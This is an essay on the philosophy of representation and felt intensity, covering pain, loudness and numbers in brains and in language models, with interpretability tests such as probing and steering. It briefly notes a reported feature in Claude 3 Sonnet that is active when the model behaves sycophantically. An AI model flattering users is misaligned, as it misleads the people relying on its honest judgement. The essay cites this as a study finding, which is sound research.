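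Shea's best example of a system that uses spacing comes from similarity judgements. The distances between brain activity patterns for different objects predict how similar a person judges the objects to be, including how that person's judgements differ from other people's. This makes it likely that the brain uses the distances. But the evidence is correlational, so another process could produce both the distances and the judgements.

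### What an analogue format adds

In an analogue representation, a magnitude in the vehicle stands for a magnitude in the world, as in a mercury thermometer. *Icons, Magnitudes, and Their Parts* treats both a thermometer and a photograph of waves as analogue. It argues that understanding such representations requires knowing what kinds of magnitude they use and what variation the scheme allows. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* considers whether structural and analogue representation are the same type. If they are, what philosophers know about one would apply to the other.

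The account also requires that there be magnitudes for a signal to represent. Peacocke (2014), in *Magnitudes*, argues that magnitudes are irreducible parts of reality and that recognising this helps to explain how perception relates us to the world. Pressure is an obvious candidate for the magnitude a signal should follow when the input is a sound, but the choice is less obvious when the input is a text describing a pain.

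A vehicle can represent a degree without being analogue. A digital thermometer represents the temperature just as well as a mercury one. A graded vehicle might also represent how certain it is that the property activating it is present, rather than the degree of that property. In *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, however, Beck (2023) argues that the perception of magnitudes often has both analogue contents and analogue vehicles, and that the vehicles help to ground the contents.

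An analogue format has practical advantages. One is that a small fault tends to cause only a small error. If the mercury in a thermometer sticks slightly, the reading might be 28 or 30 instead of 29, whereas a faulty digit on a digital display could change 29 to 79. Shea makes a similar point about organised signs. A bee that follows a slightly inaccurate dance still flies in roughly the right direction. Comparison can also be simple, since a circuit that detects the higher of two firing rates can find the louder of two sounds without a separate rule for every pair. These advantages explain why evolution or training might favour analogue signals, but they are not evidence that a particular graded signal represents a degree.

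### Representing a mild pain as severe

A theory of representation should allow for errors, such as a thermometer reading 40 °C in a room at 20 °C. Covariation alone cannot account for them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is the case only if it is the case. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

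A weaker correlation between signal and temperature still does not determine when the signal is wrong. Suppose that a signal of 40 occurs when healthy skin is at 48 °C and when burned skin is at 42 °C. We could say that the signal represents 48 °C and is wrong about the burned skin, or that it represents "48 °C on healthy skin or 42 °C on burned skin" and is right both times. The correlation fits both descriptions, so calling either response an error requires a further standard.

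On Shea's account, the standard for whether a signal is correct comes from its past success. If withdrawing in response to a signal of 40 became established because it prevented burns at 48 °C, the signal overstates the temperature when burned skin produces it at 42 °C. But the extra sensitivity of burned skin may have evolved to protect it while it heals. In that case, the signal might represent the threat to the skin rather than its temperature, and 40 could be correct at both temperatures.

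The same reasoning applies to a language model that reads about someone who has taken 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol. The model would represent the dose as severe if it entered the state that normally represents 16,000 milligrams and later layers used that state in the usual way, perhaps to produce advice to call an ambulance. If the model's states did not vary with the dose, it would have no representation of severity that could be wrong. If it represented the dose as small but recommended an ambulance because of a general tendency toward caution, the mistake would not be in its representation of the dose.

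Errors can also come in degrees. Shea considers two interpretations of a brain's number register that has a value of 6.3 when there are six objects. A range of values might all represent six, so that 6.3 is correct, or the value might represent a quantity of roughly 6.3 and be slightly wrong. On the second interpretation, the size of the error can explain how far the behaviour misses its target. A system that represents probabilities can also be wrong about them. Suppose that a state represents a 90% chance of mild pain and a 10% chance of severe pain, but the two are equally common when the state occurs. Shea suggests measuring the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 0.74 bits here and would be zero if the represented chances were correct.

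Some philosophers do not treat the possibility of error as a separate requirement for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its criteria because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its purposes. Chalmers regards it mainly as a test of whether a theory of content is adequate. Even if he is right, errors are valuable evidence, because when the signal does not match the real degree, the system's behaviour can show which of the two controls it.

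### Harding's three tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns these demands into experiments on language models. Her three criteria for representation are that a network's activations carry information about a property, that the network uses this information to perform a task, and that the activations could misrepresent the property.

A probe that succeeds on new inputs satisfies the information criterion. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher alters the activations so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. If the network uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. In one example, a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information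 about singular and plural changes both probabilities to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the change is not evidence that it was using the information.

The third test uses the model's mistakes. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it processed "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again without changing other properties. If the model now assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

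A test of this kind succeeded on a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Probes recovered the board from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations so that a black tile became white, the network's moves suited the altered board. But a tile's colour is a category, and showing that a signal represents a degree requires additional tests.

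Harding's method uses a finite set of labels, which need not have an order. A probe trained on "mild", "moderate" and "severe" is penalised equally for giving a severe pain a 40% chance of being mild or a 40% chance of being moderate. It could pass without showing that the network puts the three in order. To test for a degree, the researcher should also set the activations to several levels in turn and check that the output changes in the same order. In the Tylenol prompts, moving the activations from the state for a safe dose towards the state for a lethal one should make the advice steadily more urgent. Removing the information about danger should make the advice equally urgent for every dose, without removing the information that the user took a painkiller.

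These tests are hard to carry out perfectly. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read an activation vector, so Harding recommends trying several plausible probes. She suggests that linear probes are often suitable, though they can mislead when a magnitude lies along a curve, as the character count does in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers also can't control for every other property, especially when two properties usually occur together. Harding therefore treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree. Her results apply to a particular task, and *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account of representation should not be limited in this way.

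### Features that may not represent anything

Chalmers warns against the common practice of naming sparse autoencoder features as if each one represented the property in its name. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. But a person can flatter others without thinking about flattery or even having the concept, so the feature may reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour without representing that tendency. Chalmers therefore prefers the neutral word "feature", which also covers concepts, propositions and states such as uncertainty.

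The warning matters for intensity because a feature might be strongly active when the model's own writing is emphatic. Its activation would then vary with how emphatic the style is, without representing how intense anything in the text is. Steering with the feature would not show which it does, since strengthening either a representation of intensity or a tendency to write emphatically could produce more emphatic text.

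It is also uncertain how much of what a network represents takes the form of features. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions whether networks represent everything as directions in activation space. Its author later wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title. If the hypothesis is wrong, some features may represent nothing, and networks may also represent things that no feature captures.

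### Is talk of content only a useful gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan argues that cognitive science doesn't strictly need representational content. In her view, Shea's theory assigns definite contents only by relying on pragmatic considerations, which depend on the purposes of whoever is giving the explanation. Content is then a heuristic, so saying that a nerve cell represents heat helps researchers think about the cell, but the full explanation of behaviour would mention only the cell's physical properties and connections. One could make the same argument about a language model, whose every calculation researchers can inspect.

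Chalmers replies to a similar argument about AI. He accepts that a description of the algorithm might predict everything a system does, but says the description would be hard for people to understand, would not explain why the system acted as it did, and could miss generalisations. For example, a thermostat with a metal strip that bends when heated and one with an electronic sensor both turn on the heating because they register that the room is cold. Separate descriptions of the strip and the sensor leave out this shared explanation. Shea adds that explaining why behaviour suits its surroundings requires describing how neural activity relates to things in the world, as well as the activity itself.

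This is a good reason to keep talking about content, but it doesn't refute Egan, who accepts that such talk is useful. The two sides would run many of the same experiments, because even a heuristic description of a signal should fit what the signal correlates with and what it does. They differ most when the evidence fits several contents equally well. If an "afraid" vector's effects fitted both danger and alarm, Egan could choose whichever description suited the purpose. Shea allows that some contents are indeterminate, but holds that the system's functions and history limit the choice.

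### Four signals compared

The table applies the demands to four signals. The relevant degrees are the level of a sound, the intensity of a person's pain, the danger of a dose and the size of a number. The table has no column for an analogue format because a signal doesn't need that format to represent a degree.

| Signal | Varies with the degree | Later processing uses it for that degree | Mirrors the order or spacing, and the system exploits this | Can be wrong |
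|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity across the auditory nerve | **Met:** total firing rises with the level of a tone | **Met:** hearing depends on the nerve, and electrical stimulation can make sounds soft or loud | **Met for order:** people can tell which of two sounds is more intense | **Met:** electrical stimulation can produce the same kind of activity without a sound |
| The brain's pain signature | **Met:** it rises with reported pain, mainly when the stimulus changes | **Untested:** scans measure the pattern without changing it | **Untested:** nobody has shown that the brain compares values of the signature | **Untested:** a mismatch with a rating could be the classifier's error |
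| The "afraid" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | **Met for dose:** activation rises with it, though certainty may rise too | **Untested:** steering with emotion vectors changes preferences, not yet judgements of danger | **Untested:** the order fits the doses, but the model may not use it | **Untested:** nobody has corrected the vector when the model misjudged a dose |
| Number geometry in Llama's late layers | **Met:** positions follow the logarithm of the number | **Unmet so far:** shifting the activations had little more effect than random shifts | **Unmet so far:** the spacing is clear, but comparisons did not seem to rely on it | **Untested:** nobody has corrected the vectors behind wrong answers |

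The entries for the auditory nerve apply to many fibres together, and to the sound's level rather than its loudness. The nerve's activity might represent sound level even if the brain has to transform that activity to produce a signal of loudness.

Researchers calculate the pain signature as a weighted sum of brain activity, but the brain itself may never compute that sum. An opioid painkiller reduces both the signature and the pain, but it could do so by acting on an earlier stage that affects them separately. If the signature is high when a person reports little pain, the person's brain may have misrepresented something, or the weights may suit that person poorly. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about what the underlying cells do, which predicting the ratings more accurately would not provide.

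The two unmet entries for numbers are provisional, because Llama might use directions that Cacioli did not test, or it might rely on the spacing in a different task. The monkeys' colour signals would also have seemed irrelevant if researchers had tested the monkeys only on motion.

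## Is the felt intensity of an experience a represented magnitude?

A signal can represent a degree without anyone feeling anything, as in a mercury thermometer. Brains may also represent things that the person isn't aware of. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, can detect and distinguish objects they are not aware of seeing. Some can avoid obstacles while walking down a hallway, according to *Mental strength* (Morales, 2023).

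An experience might also feel more or less intense to the person who has it without representing a degree of anything. David Papineau argues in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* that how an experience feels is very different from what would make it accurate. *Michael Tye on pain and representational content* (2005) claims that pains don't represent by their nature, but can represent when the person attends to them. On this view, an ache the person isn't attending to could be mild or severe without representing anything. A theory of representation therefore doesn't settle whether felt intensity is a represented degree, a property of the experience itself, or something else.

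### Pain as a measurement of the body

Representationalists hold that how an experience feels depends on what it represents. *Pain and representation* traces this view of pain to David Armstrong and George Pitcher, who thought pain is a form of perception. Tracking representationalists add that conscious experience consists of tracking features of the environment in a certain way (Bourget and Mendelovici 2013, *Tracking representationalism*).

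Brian Cutter and Michael Tye proposed a tracking theory of pain in 2011. Martinez quotes their definition of representation in *Tye's new take on pain*. Roughly, a state represents a condition if, in optimal circumstances, someone is in the state when and only when the condition holds, and because it holds. Optimal circumstances are those in which natural selection or individual development designed the system to work.

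Cutter and Tye hold that a pain represents a disturbance of a certain type in part of the body, and represents that disturbance as bad for the person to some degree. The type includes the disturbance's size, shape and intensity. Representing the type accounts for the pain's sensory intensity, and representing the badness accounts for its unpleasantness. A stubbed toe might hurt less after a minute because the disturbance is represented as weaker, as less harmful, or both.

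This theory explains pain in the same way as sight and hearing, and it accounts for errors such as pain in a missing limb, which represents a disturbance that isn't there. It also ties felt intensity to something researchers can in principle measure in the body. Even Adam Pautz, one of its main critics, says a theory of this kind may be the best hope for a naturalistic account of consciousness.

Martinez objects that Cutter and Tye's theory can't explain pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel the sensory side of pain but are not bothered by it. The experience would have to represent the bodily disturbance accurately but misrepresent how bad it is. But people probably evolved to detect cuts in conditions where cuts were harmful, so the optimal conditions for sensing a cut are also those for sensing its badness. Cutter and Tye could reply that separate signals carry the two contents,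 so a drug or brain injury could disrupt one and leave the other intact, even if both evolved in the same environment. Researchers also dispute how to interpret asymbolia, although *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* (Duval and Klein, 2025) defends the standard interpretation.

In the discussion below Martinez's post, Pautz objects to the word "because" in the definition. He imagines a detector that beeps at red objects in a place where everything red is also radioactive. If one of the objects lost its radioactivity, the detector would still beep, so it responds to redness and not to radioactivity. Similarly, an injury that usually does little harm would cause the same mild pain if bacteria happened to make it dangerous. The pain therefore seems to represent the injury rather than how harmful it is.

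Martinez accepts this point but notes that Tye's earlier definition required only a causal correlation under optimal conditions. Shea's theory also avoids the problem, because on that theory what pain represents depends on the correlation that explains why avoiding such injuries was useful, which is the correlation with harm. Pautz's example therefore counts against Cutter and Tye's definition more than against the general idea that pain represents a degree of harm.

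### A better match with the brain

In *The real trouble with phenomenal externalism*, Pautz (2014) objects more broadly that pain and loudness match neural activity better than they match the stimulus. He uses evidence from psychophysics and neuroscience to argue for a brain-based theory of consciousness. In Stevens's ratings, for example, doubling the current makes an electric shock feel about 11 times as strong. If felt intensity were simply the current that the experience represents, it should only double. The extra growth seems to come from the nervous system.

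But a tracking theorist also expects a close match with neural activity, because that activity carries the representation. A slightly faulty thermometer's reading matches the height of its mercury better than the temperature of the room, but the reading still represents the room's temperature. So a close match with the brain doesn't settle which theory is right. Pautz needs cases where, in optimal conditions, the brain activity and the feeling change together while whatever the experience represents stays the same.

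How closely felt intensity matches neural activity also depends on where researchers measure that activity. Loudness doesn't grow in proportion to the total firing of the auditory nerve, and after a burn on the palm, heat hurts more even though C-fibre nociceptors fire less. Some activity deeper in the brain may match better, but the match is weaker evidence if researchers selected that activity because it matched.

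A tracking theorist can also say that the experience of a shock represents something other than current. The heat produced in tissue grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. That is closer to the elevenfold increase in felt intensity, though still well short of it, and the risk of injury might grow faster than the heat. It is harder to think of a physical property that grows as the 0.67 power of sound pressure, as loudness does, without inventing one to fit.

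Pautz's argument is strongest if "11 times as strong" is literally true. He cites experiments by the pain researcher Donald Price, who concluded that people's marks on a line form a ratio scale of pain. Colin Klein, who wrote a reply to Pautz with David Hilbert, doubts that this follows, because he thinks most such studies assume that pain is a continuous quantity and then test how well the scale measures it. Morales also doubts that it means anything to call a toothache twice as strong as a headache, although we can say which is stronger. If only the order is real, the shock example does not support Pautz's argument, because a stronger current still produces a stronger pain.

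Klein rejects tracking theories for another reason. He thinks pain represents nothing and consists entirely of commands, such as "Don't move your ankle", which Shea would call directive content. On his view, each command has a priority, and that priority is the pain's intensity. Klein suggests that an order of priorities could be enough. Someone who is both hungry and thirsty needs to know which problem to deal with first, not whether one is twice as bad as the other.

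### A jump at the pain threshold

Soland argues that felt intensity doesn't follow the stimulus even when the stimulus changes smoothly. Heat usually starts to hurt at about 108 °F (42 °C). If felt intensity represented temperature, a rise from 106 to 108 °F should feel much like a rise from 104 to 106. Instead, she says, felt intensity rises sharply at the threshold, although nothing outside the body does.

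At the threshold, warmth turns into pain, which is a change of quality, and the sensation becomes unpleasant, but its sensory intensity may not jump. Unpleasantness and sensory intensity usually rise together, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other. One could test her claim by having people adjust a tone until it seems as strong as the heat, while ignoring whether the heat hurts. If they made the tone much louder as soon as the heat passed 108 °F, that would support a jump in intensity.

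Soland's argument also assumes that warmth and pain represent the same thing. Park (2017) argues that pain represents actual or potential damage. If that is right and warmth represents temperature, there is no reason to expect one to continue smoothly from the other. Park's view can also explain the burned palm, because the same heat may be more dangerous to injured skin. Soland's argument as it stands therefore counts against the view that pain represents temperature, but not against the view that it represents damage.

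Someone could revise the argument to apply to damage too. If the danger is zero up to 42 °C and then rises steadily, the first pain should be very faint, because the danger it represents is slight. If the danger instead doubles with every degree, pain should grow quickly, but no more abruptly at 42 °C than at 44 °C. Neither version predicts a jump in pain at the threshold.

Cutter and Tye can't easily say that pain exaggerates small dangers, though other representationalists might. On their theory, a state represents whatever it goes with in optimal conditions, so a state that normally goes with slight danger represents slight danger, however strong it feels. They would need a danger that rises suddenly, such as the chance that the heat will injure the skin before the person can pull away. Whether that chance rises sharply near 42 °C depends on facts about burns and reaction times.

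### Intensity as attention

Soland proposes that sensory intensity reflects salience, by which she means how much attentional processing the brain gives to its representation of the harmful stimulus. This fits the evidence that distraction reduces pain. It could also explain the jump, if painful heat takes up far more attention than slightly cooler heat that doesn't hurt.

But the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why attention should rise so suddenly. Soland cites contrast as a main cause of salience. If contrast depends on differences in temperature, it is no greater between 106 and 108 °F than between 104 and 106. So the brain must give extra priority to signals from nociceptors. That is plausible, but much of the explanation then depends on that priority.

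Morales argues that attention can't be the source of a pain's intensity. A stubbed toe attracts attention because it hurts, so the pain must come first. Attention also changes pain only within limits, since concentrating on a weak pain doesn't normally make it excruciating. Soland can reply that much attentional processing is involuntary and begins before the person notices the pain. Morales accepts that unconscious attention may help bring a pain into awareness. The reply is reasonable, but Soland then needs a measure of this processing that doesn't rely on how strong the pain feels.

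Morales also distinguishes intensity from salience. When someone looks at a polka-dot dress, no dot stands out, yet the experience of each dot has some strength. This is a good objection to equating intensity with how much a stimulus stands out from its surroundings. It works less well against Soland, because every dot the person sees could still receive some processing.

In a related theory, Burgess (2026, *Pains You Can't Ignore*) defines intensity as the degree to which a pain demands involuntary attention. He explains it using a global workspace, a system that makes selected information available to many processes in the brain. On this view, intensity belongs to how the brain represents a pain, not to what the pain represents. The theory could differ from Soland's when someone is absorbed in a difficult task, because the pain might receive little processing while still demanding a lot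 of attention. If the person later says that the pain was mild during the task, that favours Soland's theory, unless the task also reduced the demand.

### One strength for all experiences

Morales thinks that pains, mental images and perceptions all have the same kind of intensity, which he calls mental strength. It determines how much of a person's stream of consciousness an experience takes up. He takes the idea from David Hume, who distinguished perceptions by their "force and liveliness". On Morales's view, a headache and a vivid daydream differ in quality and content but both fall on one scale of strength.

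Mental strength isn't the same as sensory intensity, because other things can affect it too. A paper cut might be more distracting than an equally intense but less unpleasant pinprick. Worrying that a pain signals serious illness can also make it stronger. The strength of a mental image depends partly on how bright, clear, detailed and stable the image is, but none of these determines it alone. People can vividly imagine a dim candle, so an experience can be strong even when the brightness it represents is low. A representationalist could reply that the image represents the dim candle in great detail. Morales accepts that content affects strength, but thinks they are different properties.

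Morales's main evidence for a common scale is that experiences of different kinds interfere with one another. A sudden pain can drive out thoughts about being late for work, and someone lost in a daydream may not notice what is happening nearby. When a visual task involves many items, people also tend to miss other things on the screen. Morales predicts that people who can't form mental images will get less pain relief from trying to imagine something than people with vivid imagery, even if both groups try equally hard.

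Interference shows that experiences compete for something, but not that they share a felt property. Two appliances on the same circuit compete for current, even if one plays music and the other heats water. Experiences might likewise compete for limited processing in the brain without sharing an intensity that the person can feel.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze raised a similar objection to the psychologist Johann Friedrich Herbart's theory that ideas compete for consciousness according to their strength. According to Textor's *Interest in Lotze* (2024), Lotze considered this theory empty because we learn which idea was stronger only by seeing which one wins. Morales has a partial answer, since people can also rate how strong their experiences are. His theory would be better supported if ratings collected separately for a sound and a pain predicted which would suppress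 the other.

### Why does distraction make pain weaker?

Morales argues that representationalists can't explain why distraction makes pain weaker. Suppose a stubbed toe causes a disturbance of 5 units, and a distracted person feels only 3. A representationalist might say the distracted brain represents the disturbance less accurately, but errors could go in either direction, so distracted people should sometimes feel 7. Morales thinks a consistent bias towards lower values would be bizarre.

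Such a bias is less strange if the brain combines its signals with expectations, as Wei and Stocker assume. Suppose it expects a disturbance of 1. With full attention, the signal might get nine times as much weight as the expectation, giving an estimate of (9 × 5 + 1) ÷ 10 = 4.6. If distraction makes the signal less reliable, so that the two get equal weight, the estimate falls to 3. The estimate is then usually too low, because people usually expect less damage than a real injury causes.

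This reply can be tested on people who expect a severe pain and get a moderate one. If someone expects a disturbance of 9 and gets one of 5, the same weights give 5.4 with full attention and 7 with distraction, so distraction should make the pain feel worse. If distraction reduced the pain instead, that would support Morales's view that attention changes a pain's strength directly.

Morales thinks attention may change the strength of visual experiences rather than what they represent, which would explain why attended patterns usually seem to have more contrast. But Zhang, Cai and Zhou found that attention made a pattern with 60% contrast seem to have less, which is hard to explain this way.

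### Sensations without degrees

Lotze went further and denied that sensations have any strength. In his view, hearing a louder tone is a sensation of something stronger, not a stronger sensation, so the degree belongs entirely to what one hears.

One of Lotze's examples is a sheet of white paper in a room that gradually gets darker. The person sees white, then darker and darker greys, and finally black. Black is as much a visual experience as white, whereas an experience that weakened with the light should end in no visual experience at all. Lotze also compares drinks of different acidity. As the acidity increases, the taste changes from pleasant to tart, which he considers a different quality rather than a higher degree of the same taste.

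Loudness is a harder case, because Lotze conceded that a tone can become louder without changing its nature, and his student Carl Stumpf concluded that sensations of tone do have intensity. Textor defends Lotze's general view by pointing out that every tone has a loudness as well as a pitch and timbre. A louder tone is therefore a different thing to hear, and we need not suppose that the hearing itself is stronger.

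These examples give good reason not to treat brightness and loudness as the strength of an experience, but they don't show that experiences have no strength. Someone could see black more or less vividly, just as they could vividly imagine a dim candle. According to Lotze, loud sounds seem to produce strong sensations because they also shake the sense organ and cause feelings, which do have degrees.

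Lotze counts pleasure and pain as feelings, which in Textor's account measure how good or bad something is for the organism. This is close to Cutter and Tye's claim that pain represents something as bad to a degree. But for Lotze the feeling itself has an intensity, while Cutter and Tye place the degree in what the pain represents. The same theory therefore need not apply to both loudness and pain.

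### Metzinger's intensity constraint

Thomas Metzinger's *Being No One* (2003) proposes ten constraints on conscious representation. One is that simple conscious contents, such as a colour or a pain, vary in intensity. Conscious Entities' *The Ego Tunnel pt 1* (2009) summarises this as our being able to distinguish levels of intensity as well as qualities. Metzinger describes constraints in terms of how things seem to the person, what the system represents, the representation's causal role, and what happens in the brain.

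On this approach, a system needs a signal that not only gets stronger but also carries information about the stimulus, and it must be able to use that information to direct attention and control action. Metzinger (2005) adds in *Précis* that people often can't form concepts of such simple contents, because perceptual memory is too coarse. A listener might hear that one tone is slightly louder than another and turn a dial to match it, but fail to recognise the same loudness the next day.

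Variation in intensity is also not enough to make a state conscious. Metzinger's minimal form of consciousness requires a system that has a single model of the world, represents that world as present now, and cannot recognise the model as a model. A pain in the foot then seems to be a fact about the foot rather than a signal about it. Wiese (2018) writes in *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness* that Metzinger's method could ultimately provide necessary and sufficient conditions for conscious representation. For now, the intensity constraint is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a test.

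### What to look for in an artificial system

To apply Cutter and Tye's theory, one would look for states that track how bad something is for the system itself. Even if the "afraid" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 accurately represents the danger of a Tylenol dose, that danger is to the user, not to the model. Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings do not imply that the model has subjective experience.

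A tracking theorist would also have to decide what counts as harm to a language model, which has no body to injure. Tracking harm to oneself can't be enough for feeling, since a car with a temperature gauge tracks whether its own engine is overheating. The theorist therefore has to explain what a system must do with this information to feel anything.

Soland and Burgess would look for competition. Researchers could give a model an arithmetic problem alongside descriptions of increasingly severe pain, and check whether its accuracy falls as the severity rises. They would need to match the descriptions for length and difficulty, and to include equally striking descriptions of other things. But competition is easy to find in these networks, because when any feature grows stronger, even one for the Golden Gate Bridge, normalisation shrinks the others. A result specific to pain would be more interesting,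 although it still wouldn't show that the model feels pain.

Morales's theory suggests looking for a single quantity that varies across states with very different contents and predicts which of them dominates later processing. The common direction for extreme adjectives may represent only the intensity that the words describe, rather than such a quantity. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's response to a detailed description of a dim candle with its response to a passing mention of a blinding light. A signal for represented brightness should be stronger for the light, while a signal for the strength of the state might be stronger for the candle. But Morales defines mental strength as a property of conscious experiences, so even a quantity that passed this test would count as mental strength only if there were separate reasons to think the model is conscious.
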